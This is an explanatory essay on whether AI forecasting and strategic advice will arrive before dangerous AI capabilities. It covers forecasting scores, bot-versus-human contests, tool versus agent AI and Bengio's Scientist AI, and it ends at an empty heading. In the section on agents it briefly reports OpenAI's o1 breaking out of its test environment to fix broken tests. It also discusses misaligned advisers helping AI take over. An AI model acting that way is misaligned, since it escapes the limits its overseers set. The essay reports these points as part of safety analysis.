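# Will AI forecasting and strategic advice mature before dangerous AI capabilities?

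## What the question asks and how forecasting skill is measured

AI forecasting is the use of artificial intelligence, now mostly large language models, to estimate the probability of future events, such as a ceasefire holding until June or a company going public before March. AI strategic advice is the use of the same kind of system to recommend what a person or institution should do. People who study the risks of advanced AI are interested in both because AI research is also producing dangerous capabilities, which could cause harm on a large scale. The main ones are helping to make biological weapons, advanced hacking, acting autonomously for long periods, and automating AI research itself. Governments and AI companies have to make decisions about these capabilities with little precedent, and better forecasts and advice could improve those decisions if they arrive in time.

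The question is whether useful AI forecasting and strategic advice will arrive before dangerous AI capabilities. If they do, a health ministry might learn that amateurs will probably be able to make a certain pathogen within two years, and tighten controls on DNA synthesis before they can. If dangerous capabilities come first, the ministry might get good forecasts only after an outbreak, when they could help only with later threats. Both could also arrive at once in the same model, and then a great deal would depend on who put it to use faster. Forecasting skill may well come before some dangerous capabilities and after others.

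*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, points out that when AI progresses quickly, systems developed a few months apart can differ greatly in ability, so speeding up a protective tool even slightly could mean it arrives before the danger it addresses instead of after it. Forethought includes forecasting tools in its list of applications worth speeding up.

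The question draws on "differential technological development", an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He argued that people have some influence over how fast technologies develop, and potentially over their order, so they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In one example, quoted in the essay *Differential technological development*, he wanted defensive nanotechnology in place before offensive nanotechnology. The working paper *Differential technology development* turns the idea into a general principle for innovation policy. It cites low-emission technologies as a precedent, which governments and others have advanced ahead of the technologies they replace. For AI, Forethought adds the practical argument that one group can often speed up a helpful tool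 on its own, whereas delaying a harmful one may take agreement among many.

### Lead time

Lead time is the interval between the arrival of useful forecasting or advisory skill and the arrival of a given dangerous capability. It is negative if the danger comes first. The useful lead time is shorter, because advice has no effect until someone trusts it and acts on it. Suppose AI advice becomes good enough to rely on in January and the dangerous capability appears the following January, a lead time of twelve months. If a ministry needs eight months to test the system and build it into its work, and the safeguard the system recommends needs six more to take effect, the useful lead time is minus two months, meaning the safeguard takes effect two months after the capability appears.

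Adoption can also fail when the estimate itself is sound. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. The joint chiefs of staff thought the plan had roughly a 30% chance of success. Before President Kennedy made his decision, they wrote to him that it had "a fair chance" without giving the number, and he allegedly took this to mean better than 30%.

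### Forecasting and advice

A forecast answers a stated question with a deadline, and events later show whether it was right. Strategic advice also requires working out which questions matter and what the options are, estimating what each option would lead to, and weighing the results against somebody's aims. Feedback on advice is slow and most of it never comes, because a government that chose one course in the Syrian civil war, for example, cannot rerun the war to see what the others would have led to. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) observe in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that policymakers often rely on conjecture about what would have happened otherwise, and fill the gaps with their favourite causal theories.

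Conditional forecasts lie between ordinary forecasts and advice. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the example of asking how a Democratic win in the next election would change the chance of a stock market crash. Forecasting the outcome of each of two possible actions comes close to advising which one to take. But only one action can be taken, so only one of the forecasts can be checked, which makes the predicted difference between them very hard to score. Alexander thinks AI already matches the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but he still considers conditional ones an open problem. A good forecasting record is therefore some evidence of skill at giving advice, but probably not strong evidence.

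The economist Tim Harford points out in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) that part of the value of a forecasting or scenario exercise comes from making experts and decision-makers think through the possibilities together. A ministry that receives only a probability from a machine misses this benefit, however accurate the probability is.

### Superforecasters

The human benchmark for forecasting comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In the 1980s he began collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts, and he reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that they did barely better than chance. Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams in forecasting tournaments sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers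 and colleagues, 2014) describes such tournaments as contests on equal terms that show which people, teams or algorithms give the more accurate probabilities on which topics. The project gathered over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events, and won every year. At the end of each year it selected the most accurate 2%, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. Mellers and colleagues report that the superforecasters stayed accurate year after year across a wide range of topics, whereas people who had scored well by luck should have fallen back towards the average the following year. The best behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often forecasters updated their forecasts.

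The IARPA questions typically resolved within twelve months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, so the tournaments demonstrated skill at near-term questions with clear answers. They are much weaker evidence of skill at forecasting ten years ahead or forecasting a technology with no precedent.

What happened after the tournaments also gives a rough idea of how long adoption takes. American intelligence had funded the tournaments, yet in November 2015 the National Intelligence Council recommended that analysts express uncertainty with seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certainly", each tied to a band of probabilities. Even rounding superforecasters' numbers to a finer scale, with eleven steps, had significantly reduced their accuracy. In 2019, at least four years after the tournaments, Mellers and colleagues wrote that numerical estimates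 were still the exception. AI forecasts may be adopted faster, since a team of superforecasters, as Alexander notes, costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and a machine forecast is far more convenient. But cost was hardly the only obstacle, since analysts could have written "30%" instead of "a fair chance" without hiring superforecasters.

### Scoring a forecast

The IARPA tournaments used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so an average above 0.25 is worse than answering 50% to every question. Some papers add up the squared errors for both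 the event and its absence, which doubles every score.

The Brier score squares errors so that forecasters do best by being honest. Suppose the score were instead the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, with higher scores being better, and the question were whether a fair die will land on six. A forecaster who gave the true chance, about 17%, would expect a score of 0.72. One who said 5% would expect 0.80, so exaggerating would improve the expected score. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, calls a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. The Brier score is proper, and so is the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses.

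Metaculus also runs contests between AI systems, known as bots, and its Pro Forecasters, top human forecasters whom it chooses for their track record and clear reasoning. It compares the two sides with a head-to-head score:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ humans' probability)

Both probabilities are those given to the actual outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm. A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a positive score means the bots were more accurate. For example, if the bots give an event a 60% probability and the humans give it 70%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.7), or about −15, when it happens. When it does not happen, the relevant probabilities are 40% and 30%, and the bots score about +29. This larger gain does not reward caution in itself, because the average score depends on how often such events happen. If the true rate is 70%, the bots lose about 2 points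 per question on average, and if it is 60%, they gain about 2.

The two scores differ on rare events, which matters for forecasting catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores for that question are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but the second forecaster trails by 230 points on the head-to-head score. A ranking by Brier score can therefore hide a tenfold error in the probability of a catastrophe.

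Either score means little on a single question. *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking*, an analysis of a contest in late 2024, describes a question about whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of the year. The Pro Forecasters gave this a 72% chance, and the top bot gave it 3%. The bot's comments put Nvidia's value at $1.2 trillion, when it was $3.6 trillion. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot gained 124 points despite this error. Averaging over many questions reduces the effect of such luck, but slowly. "Parity" therefore means only that no statistically significant difference was found between two sides. Metaculus warns in its analysis of a spring 2026 contest that this is different from a tie, because a real gap can go undetected with about a hundred questions.

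### What counts as mature, and as dangerous

AI forecasting has probably matured if that means matching superforecasters on the usual kind of question. The Forecasting Research Institute reached this conclusion in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In *The Copier Line* (2026), a writer called Dominus applies a higher standard, asking whether a forecaster who has seen the price on a prediction market, where people bet on events, can improve on it. As of 11 August 2026, no forecaster on ForecastBench, human or machine, had clearly done so. The standard for advice would be higher still, because it would require showing that people who use the system make better decisions than people who do not.

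Superforecasters may be a poor benchmark for forecasting AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about AI against 18 months of events and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. An AI system could match superforecasters on elections and interest rates and still give poor warning of the next dangerous capability. It might not share their tendency to underestimate AI progress, but a general accuracy score would not show whether it did.

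"Dangerous" is just as open to interpretation, and Forethought's argument about order includes no threshold for calling a capability dangerous. In biology alone, the threshold could be a model that answers expert questions about viruses, one that measurably helps a novice in the laboratory, or one that helps the novice all the way to producing a weapon. These could arrive years apart. A claim about which came first has to state the thresholds for both forecasting and danger, because a low one for forecasting and a high one for danger would put forecasting well ahead, while reversing them would put it behind.

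### Capability bundling and scaffolds

All of this depends on forecasting skill and dangerous capabilities being able to arrive at different times. The main reason to doubt that they can is capability bundling, the tendency of different AI skills to improve together because they rest on the same underlying ability. Forecasting requires finding information, modelling the world and reasoning under uncertainty, and Metaculus also ties it to long-term planning and understanding human motives. An AI system needs much the same abilities to plan a cyberattack. There is also direct evidence of bundling from the late-2024 contest, in which Metaculus entered four bots that had the same instructions and differed only in their language model. The *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking* analysis found that newer models forecast more accurately.

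However, forecasting can also be improved with a scaffold, a program around a model that makes it search for news, split up questions, forecast several times and combine the results. The winning bot of that contest, which the software engineer Phil Godzin built in under 40 hours, is an example. It first grouped related questions so that the probabilities of rival outcomes would add up sensibly. It then gathered news from two services and had a model summarise what was relevant. Finally, it collected eight separate forecasts, three from OpenAI's GPT-4o and five from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, threw out the two most extreme and averaged the other six. Godzin trained no new model, so he improved forecasting without making the existing models any better at biology or hacking.

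Alexander estimates that general-purpose models, such as ChatGPT and Claude without special equipment, trail the specialised forecasting systems by only about six months. If he is right, deliberate work on forecasting currently gives a head start of roughly six months over waiting for the next general model. The intelligence agencies took several times longer than that, so an institution that moved at their pace would lose the head start.

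## Arguments about which skills should arrive first

Lukas Finnveden (2024) argues in *Project ideas* that it is unclear whether AI will learn to analyse the hardest AI policy problems before or after it gains the capabilities that cause them. He is objecting to a common reason for leaving these problems until later, which is that AI will by then be able to help solve them. There are reasonable arguments for both orders, most of which depend on how AI systems learn and what companies will pay for.

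### Why forecasting and advice might come late

In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Finnveden divides AI work into "understanding" (forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy) and "building" (coding, AI research, biological research and robotics). He suspects, though not confidently, that favouring understanding would make the world safer. Because the two differ in four ways, he thinks it may be possible to speed up one without the other. The same differences suggest that building will come first if nobody intervenes.

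Building usually gives better feedback. A program passes or fails its tests within seconds, and a model in training can try again thousands of times, whereas feedback on policy is slow or missing. Precise mathematical models are also easier to make and more useful for technology. An engineer can calculate the load on a bridge, but nobody has equally good equations for whether a coalition government will survive. Technology is more modular, too. Someone can improve one component without knowing much about the rest, while a forecast of whether that government will survive may depend on its budget, a court case, the polls and the prime minister's health. Understanding is also more political. The text that a model learns from and the judgments of the people who grade its answers both contain plenty of bias, which somebody has to correct for.

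Finnveden allows exceptions to all four, and biology looks like a big one. A laboratory experiment can take weeks and then fail for reasons nobody can identify, whereas an attempt to break into a computer succeeds or fails almost at once. So the argument is a fairly good reason to expect advanced hacking and automated AI research to arrive before good strategic advice, but a weaker reason to expect the same of help with biological weapons.

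Commercial incentives also favor coding and AI research over strategic advice. A company that automates coding can sell the result immediately, and one that automates AI research can use it to build its next model, while advice to a health ministry offers neither benefit. Finnveden thinks companies already have huge incentives to make AI systems better at long tasks, so he advises people who want to improve forecasting to work on something other than long tasks. He can imagine the leading AI companies either putting steady effort into forecasting and strategic analysis or using their systems almost entirely for technical research, though he admits that this uncertainty may only reflect his own ignorance.

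The order so far fits the argument reasonably well. In July 2026, the blogger Daniel Reeves wrote in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that the newest models were rapidly surpassing the best humans at much of mathematics and coding. That month, the Forecasting Research Institute reported only parity in forecasting.

Strategic advice could take even longer. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Wei Dai (2026) observes that training in high-level strategy depends on human evaluators because feedback is lacking. He still expects high-level strategy to be easier to train than philosophy, because its purpose is clearer and it builds on lower-level strategy, which is easier to teach.

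Another problem is extracting what a model has learned. Finnveden gives the example of an AI that learns to predict share prices. It might develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world, but its developer would see only its price predictions.

### Why they might come early

Language models learn a great deal about the world before anyone trains them to forecast, because they start by learning to predict vast amounts of text, including history, law, economics and news. Finnveden expects this to give them some baseline understanding of the subjects relevant to forecasting and strategy. Part of the remaining work is to draw that knowledge out, which is probably quicker than teaching it from scratch.

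Short-range forecasting also provides more feedback than the comparison with coding suggests. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others automatically from databases of armed conflicts, economic statistics and share prices. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the benchmark's software collects new questions and outcomes every night. Finnveden imagines a further step, in which one AI system writes questions about tomorrow's newspaper, a second forecasts the answers, and a third reads the paper the next day to score them. This would require no human involvement, so the supply of training questions would grow with available computing power.

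Commercial incentives also favor forecasting to some extent, because accurate forecasts are worth money to traders. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports meeting a startup founder who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Trading profits reward work on forecasting, mainly on questions that people bet on, but give little incentive to improve strategic advice.

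Forecasts have also become cheap to produce. Alexander asked a system from FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system used several subagents, cited 212 sources and answered 7%. This took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the question. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could be wrong, and nobody can score the forecasts until 2040.

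Cheap forecasts would help most if people used them, and human forecasting has never become widespread. Finnveden guesses that good forecasting habits are useful, but not useful enough to let an outsider outcompete experienced professionals, so professions have had little pressure to change. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily because AI developers already measure performance with numbers, and because AI systems will eventually have so many other advantages over human experts that institutions will want to switch anyway.

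### How the time horizon changes the answer

Finnveden also describes how he expects future forecasting systems to learn, and in his account some kinds of forecasting can arrive early and others late. Short-horizon questions, such as what tomorrow's newspaper will report, provide enough data to train a model directly on outcomes, and the model can learn rules of thumb that nobody could put into words.

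Finnveden thinks medium-horizon questions, which resolve in one to twelve months, will provide too little data to train models directly on outcomes. Developers can still have different systems reason in different ways, see which ways lead to better forecasts, and train models to use them. Beyond a year, he expects no outcomes to train on. Human feedback would have to take their place, and people would need some idea of which arguments to rate highly. Finnveden suggests using medium-horizon questions to find out. The lessons would have to be ones people can understand and apply elsewhere, for example that arguments from analogy tend to do badly. A very long prompt that works for unknown reasons would be no use, because nobody could tell whether it would still work for forecasts ten years ahead.

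Data gets scarce quickly as forecasts look further ahead. Asking one question after another, a developer can pose and score 365 one-day questions in a year, twelve one-month questions, or a single one-year question. Asking thousands of one-year questions at once helps less than it seems to, because all the answers come from the same year. If a financial crisis pushes many of them in one direction, the model may learn mostly what that year was like.

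One way round this is to train a model only on old text and ask it about what happened afterwards. Finnveden would like to see competent models with no data from the last three years, or even the last thirty or three hundred. Later information is hard to keep out, because publishers update old articles and search results can reveal how things turned out. An early forecasting system by Halawi and colleagues avoided the problem by using only a few websites with reliable dates, which cut it off from most of the web. Too little text survives from before 1900 to train a model on that alone, so modern AI systems would have to write much of the training material, and they might include information about the twentieth century.

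AI could match the best human forecasters on questions about the next few months and still be poor at questions about the next five years. Which horizon matters depends on the safeguard. If tighter controls on DNA synthesis take six months to introduce, a medium-horizon forecast can give enough warning. An international treaty may take years to negotiate, so a government would need a long-horizon forecast to know that it should start, and long-horizon forecasting is the hardest kind to train.

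### Forethought's argument about the first transformation

In Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut ask which of AI's major effects on the world will come first, and describe three possible paths. In one, AI changes little until a breakthrough sets off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, and the world suddenly faces systems far more capable than people. In another, AI first speeds up research and much of the economy, and people learn by trial and error to handle AI agents of roughly human ability. In the third, which they call "epistemics first", AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, so by the time more powerful systems arrive, people who use the right tools understand their situation better than anyone can today.

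The three lean towards some version of epistemics first. They think current AI systems are already close to ones that could change how people make sense of the world. Technologies rarely improve in sudden large jumps, so there should be a period when AI is powerful enough to change a great deal but is not yet superintelligent. The notes to Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, a longer version of the essay, give reasons why adoption could also be quick. Three years after ChatGPT appeared, about a billion people were using chatbots every week. A forecasting system could reach the public with far fewer users, because journalists could consult it for their articles, much as weather reports pass on satellite data. An email provider can give a new spam filter to all its customers without any of them choosing to install it.

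These reasons make it likely that something important will happen before superintelligence, but they give much less support to the claim that better forecasting and advice will come before other transformations. The essay's list of possible early transformations includes widespread access to dangerous knowledge about biological weapons and hacking, which also doesn't require superintelligence and could come before good forecasting. The essay expresses more confidence that the order matters than about what the order will be, and it suggests that investment could change it.

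An early transformation of this kind might not be good. The essay warns that AI built into everyday platforms could manipulate people instead of informing them. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum added that a government with authoritarian tendencies might get superior strategic advice first and use it to entrench itself, without misleading anyone and perhaps without the public learning that the technology existed. Vaintrob agreed that who gets access matters, as well as what the tools do. Another reply pointed out that it is often easier to check whether a plan concentrates power than to devise one that does, which helps defenders as long as they can see the plan. A government that kept its AI adviser secret would deny them that advantage. Lead time can therefore differ between institutions, and a few offices might have excellent advice years before the public health agencies that need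 it.

### Is there much room above the best humans?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, predict that AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly teams of humans with simple automated tools. They expect this because they believe trained humans are already close to the limit set by "irreducible error", the part of a forecaster's error that comes from randomness in the events themselves and that no amount of skill can remove. In chess, by contrast, human limitations leave a great deal of room for a machine to do better.

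Reeves agrees with them about forecasting. In a 2010 study, he and his co-authors compared prediction markets with simple statistical models on American football, baseball and film revenues, and found that the markets were only slightly better. He compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather.

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Alexander replies that sport is a misleading case because leagues try to make it unpredictable, using salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. In the study's sports data, the prediction markets beat always answering 50% by 0.04 on the Brier score, while the Metaculus Pro Forecasters, who answered mostly geopolitical questions, beat it by 0.13. He adds that some questions about technology may involve very little chance, so someone who understood AI and economics well enough might be able to work out whether AI will take most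 human jobs by 2050.

Alexander also estimates how good AI forecasting could get, using a scale on which an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI improves on human forecasters by as much as the prediction markets in Reeves's study improved on simple models, it would score 56. If its lead over them matches that of chess programs over grandmasters, it would score 85. When a market gives an event a 50% chance and the event then happens, forecasters this good would on average have given it between 54% and 62%. Alexander admits that some of this arithmetic is rough, and he relied increasingly on AI for help with it. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will become far better than top human forecasters.

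To refute Narayanan and Kapoor, an AI system would have to do more than repeat market prices. It would have to beat a team of trained forecasters equipped with simple tools, by a clear margin and in more than one contest, on geopolitical questions whose answers nobody yet knew. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. The organisers would also have to decide in advance what counts as "meaningfully" beating the human team. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human faults such as poor calibration (probabilities that are consistently too high or too low). The organisers could correct the human forecasts for such faults before comparing them with the AI's.

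No such result exists yet. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the latest Metaculus contest, the Pro Forecasters scored only 0.26 points higher than the ten best bots, a difference far from statistically significant. The bots had been 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025. The near-tie is consistent with AI having reached a ceiling, but also with AI overtaking humans and happening to be level with them this summer.

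A modest AI lead would also be hard to detect. Alexander's lower estimate, 54% where the market gives 50%, would add at most about 8 points to the head-to-head score, and his upper estimate at most about 22. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists margins of error of roughly 9 to 11 points either way for four earlier Metaculus contests. A single contest of that size would probably be too imprecise to detect a lead at the bottom of Alexander's range, and halving the margin of error would take about four times as many questions. In July 2026, Alexander expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two, but it could take longer if the true lead is small.

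The wording of a test can also determine its result. *AI and Its Consequences*, a list of predictions, asked whether AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. It specified humans working without AI assistance, who are easier to beat than a team with tools. On Wilson's leaderboard of individuals, the best bot finished above six of the ten Pro Forecasters, so arguably the answer is yes. But the contest had 274 bots, so the top bot's rank was partly luck.

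If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, forecasting has in one sense already matured first, because it is close to its maximum accuracy. It would still become cheaper and faster, but not much more accurate as the dangers grew. Reeves expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most things and thinks forecasting is one of the exceptions, so for him a limit on forecasting is no reassurance about AI's other abilities. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to make arguments about what it cannot do irrelevant. This is a fair answer to claims about the limits of machine skill, but a weaker answer to claims that some forecasting error is irreducible, because even a far more intelligent forecaster could not predict a fair coin toss.

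### Would good advisers warn against an intelligence explosion?

If AI advice became good before an intelligence explosion began, it might help prevent one. Dai suggests that AI systems with enough strategic competence may realise that rapid self-improvement is too dangerous, because they are not yet good enough at strategy, philosophy or alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend). They could then use argument and advice to help people arrange a pause.

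Finnveden gives a reason why such advice could matter a great deal. Very few people want AI to seize power, so he thinks that most of the risk comes from people who underestimate the danger. If he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about it, his own estimate of the chance of an AI takeover would more than halve. For a warning to have this effect, though, several things would have to be true:

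- The adviser would have to arrive in time. If companies automate AI research before AI can give good strategic advice, as the argument from feedback suggests, the explosion could be under way before anyone had an adviser worth consulting.
- The danger would have to be real, and the adviser able to recognise it. There are no past intelligence explosions to learn from, which makes this an extreme case of a long-horizon question. One reader of Dai's essay thought that ordinary reasoning might be enough, since a system could notice that the leading experts disagree dramatically about whether alignment is on track and conclude that slowing down is prudent.
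- Training would have to leave the warning intact. Another reader worried that developers would train their systems to be biased against accurate assessments of the risk. They could also do this by accident, by rewarding answers that please users.
- The adviser would have to share its users' aims. Dai warns that greater strategic competence could help misaligned systems take over, so the same skill could add to the danger.
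- People would have to believe it. Alexander asked the systems from FutureSearch and Preseen about a US–China treaty to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and they put its chances at 1% and 2.2%. His own movement was putting its money and energy into such a treaty. He decided that the question was outside what the systems were good at, and acknowledged that he had rejected their advice the first time it really challenged him.
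- The people who believed it would have to be able to act together.

Coordination is probably the hardest of these. One of Dai's readers pointed out that plenty of strategically competent people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but they have not been able to coordinate the world to stop it. An AI adviser that agreed with them would strengthen their case but would not solve the coordination problem. Another reader argued that advisers used by different groups would need a common basis for trusting each other's reasoning. He expected strategic competence to improve along with general capability, but thought shared trust would take deliberate work on auditing and institutions.

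An adviser might therefore achieve more by working on the terms of an agreement than by repeating the warning. Finnveden suggests AI could help develop treaties and monitoring systems. A government that already fears an intelligence explosion, but doubts its rivals would honour a pause, needs a reliable way to check on them more than a better estimate of the risk.

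## Whether a good predictor or adviser must also be a dangerous system

An AI adviser that helped rival governments agree on a treaty would need to predict how each would react to a proposal, compare plans that unfold over years, and work out what information was missing and where to find it. These abilities all have harmful uses. A system that can predict which argument will persuade a minister can also find one that will mislead her. Planning and looking for information are as useful in a cyberattack as in a negotiation. If this is right, nobody can build a very good strategic adviser without also building much of what makes a system dangerous, and good strategic advice could arrive almost no earlier than dangerous capabilities.

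The argument is fairly convincing about the abilities a good predictor or adviser needs, but weaker on whether a system with those abilities must be dangerous, because abilities do harm only when the system or a person uses them. Some researchers think a system could have all of these abilities and still only answer questions. An adviser must also be honest to be useful, but honesty is separate from ability.

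### Tool AI

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI", which recommends options and leaves the decision to the user. He did so in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on AI risk. The passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* uses the example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores possible routes on distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can reject that route, and the program has no reason to trick anyone into accepting it because it is not trying to maximise anything.

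Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely results and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. He thought programmers could separate calculation from action in most or all modern software, and could therefore choose to build tools.

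Using a system only as a tool makes that system safer but does little to keep the dangerous ability scarce. Nearly all of the difficulty is in working out the plan, so anyone who has a tool that plans well needs only a little more programming to make an agent that plans equally well. A health ministry could use its adviser purely as a tool, but it could not stop a less careful user from connecting the same model to a browser and a bank account. The essay *LLMs as a planning overhang* suggests that planners that take no action themselves will act as an accelerant once agents arrive. If so, good early advice could make the later danger more sudden.

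A tool's advice might also lead people to build agents. Stuart Armstrong points out in *Tools want to become agents* that the best plan makes the best use of the available resources, and that a capable AI is itself one of its owner's resources. A ministry that asked how to detect outbreaks sooner might get the sensible advice to let the AI monitor hospital records and order tests on its own.

### Do agents forecast better than tools?

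The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will displace tools, partly because people want results more than advice and waiting for human approval takes time. If human review takes half the time of each trading decision, improving the trading program can at most double the trading speed. Branwen also describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

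He also expects agents to be more intelligent, because an agent can improve its answers by choosing what to read, how long to think and which experiments to run. Since an agent can always choose not to act, it should do at least as well as a tool if it has had enough experience to learn when acting does not help.

The economic argument looks right for traders, because a system that bets as soon as the news changes will beat one that waits for somebody to read its forecast. It is less convincing for a health ministry, which rarely has to decide within seconds and usually needs an official to approve the decision anyway. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

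Forecasting gives him some support on accuracy. Good forecasting systems, such as the FutureSearch one that Alexander tried, search for information and work in many steps. Without search, a model would have no information about anything that happened after its training data ended, which would be a serious handicap on most questions about current events.

Search may matter less for other kinds of question. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models read recent language-processing papers and their code, search the literature and propose 415 small experiments. The models also estimated the probability that each result would pass a stated threshold. Kanke then asked a fresh copy of each model to make the same forecasts from only the paper and the proposals. The models that had done the research were not measurably more accurate than the fresh copies. However, Kanke deliberately chose papers too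 new to have much follow-up work, so there may have been little for the models to find.

Forecasting therefore seems to require only limited agency, mostly choosing what to read and when to stop. A developer can build a scaffold that allows only this, but the model inside may still have wider tendencies. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Many forecasting systems run on general-purpose models of this kind, and a restrictive scaffold limits what the model can do in that system without undoing its training.

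### Scientist AI

One answer is to train a predictor that never acquires goals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed this, under the name "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They hoped it could help human researchers and act as a guardrail on AI agents. In June 2025, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero divides agency into affordances (what a system can do in the world), goal-directedness and intelligence, and wants a system with a lot of intelligence and very little of the other two.

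*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to let a predictor learn from human writing without learning to imitate human drives. Software first relabels the training data to record who claimed what. For example, an article saying that a minister will resign becomes a record that a newspaper reported this. Only things like direct measurements and proofs are labelled as facts. The predictor then has to estimate whether the minister really would resign, as one possible explanation for the newspaper's report.

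Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its predictions, a property called consequence invariance. A forecaster rewarded whenever its published forecasts came true might learn to predict bank runs, because a public warning can start one. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data, so it could not be rewarded for influencing events, though it could still predict the effects of a warning.

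Separate code, which people can inspect, handles searches and other tool use. The predictor estimates how much releasing each proposed answer would raise the odds of serious harm, and the system withholds the answer if the increase exceeds a set amount. This design somewhat weakens Branwen's argument, because the whole system can act in many steps even though the predictor has no aims.

The paper's main mathematical result is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

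chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of predictors that would be dangerous, among those that fit the data about equally well, before training favours any of them. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and C to be small because training never rewards such errors. They base these expectations on reasoning rather than measurements, and LawZero has so far proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

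Scientist AI is still unfinished. The paper lists requirements for the relabelling software but does not supply a complete algorithm. In July 2026 NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale. In November Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction. Nobody yet knows how well it will forecast. General-purpose models already forecast about as well as superforecasters on the usual questions, so a safe predictor could easily arrive after the capabilities it is meant to warn about.

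Even a finished Scientist AI would contain dangerous knowledge. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper about safety checks on whole AI systems, describes a hypothetical agent that proposes to install a software patch while Scientist AI forecasts the consequences. To do this well, Scientist AI must predict whether the patch would let an attacker in, and an attacker could use the same prediction. Someone with unrestricted access could describe a thousand possible attacks, ask how likely each was to succeed and choose the best, which is the calculation that Karnofsky's tools and agents have in common. The guardrail should refuse such questions, so preventing this misuse would depend heavily on nobody removing it. Bengio and colleagues say that their argument does not cover misuse or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*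 (2026), the organisation is now researching how to extend the system to agents.

### Learning strategy from little data

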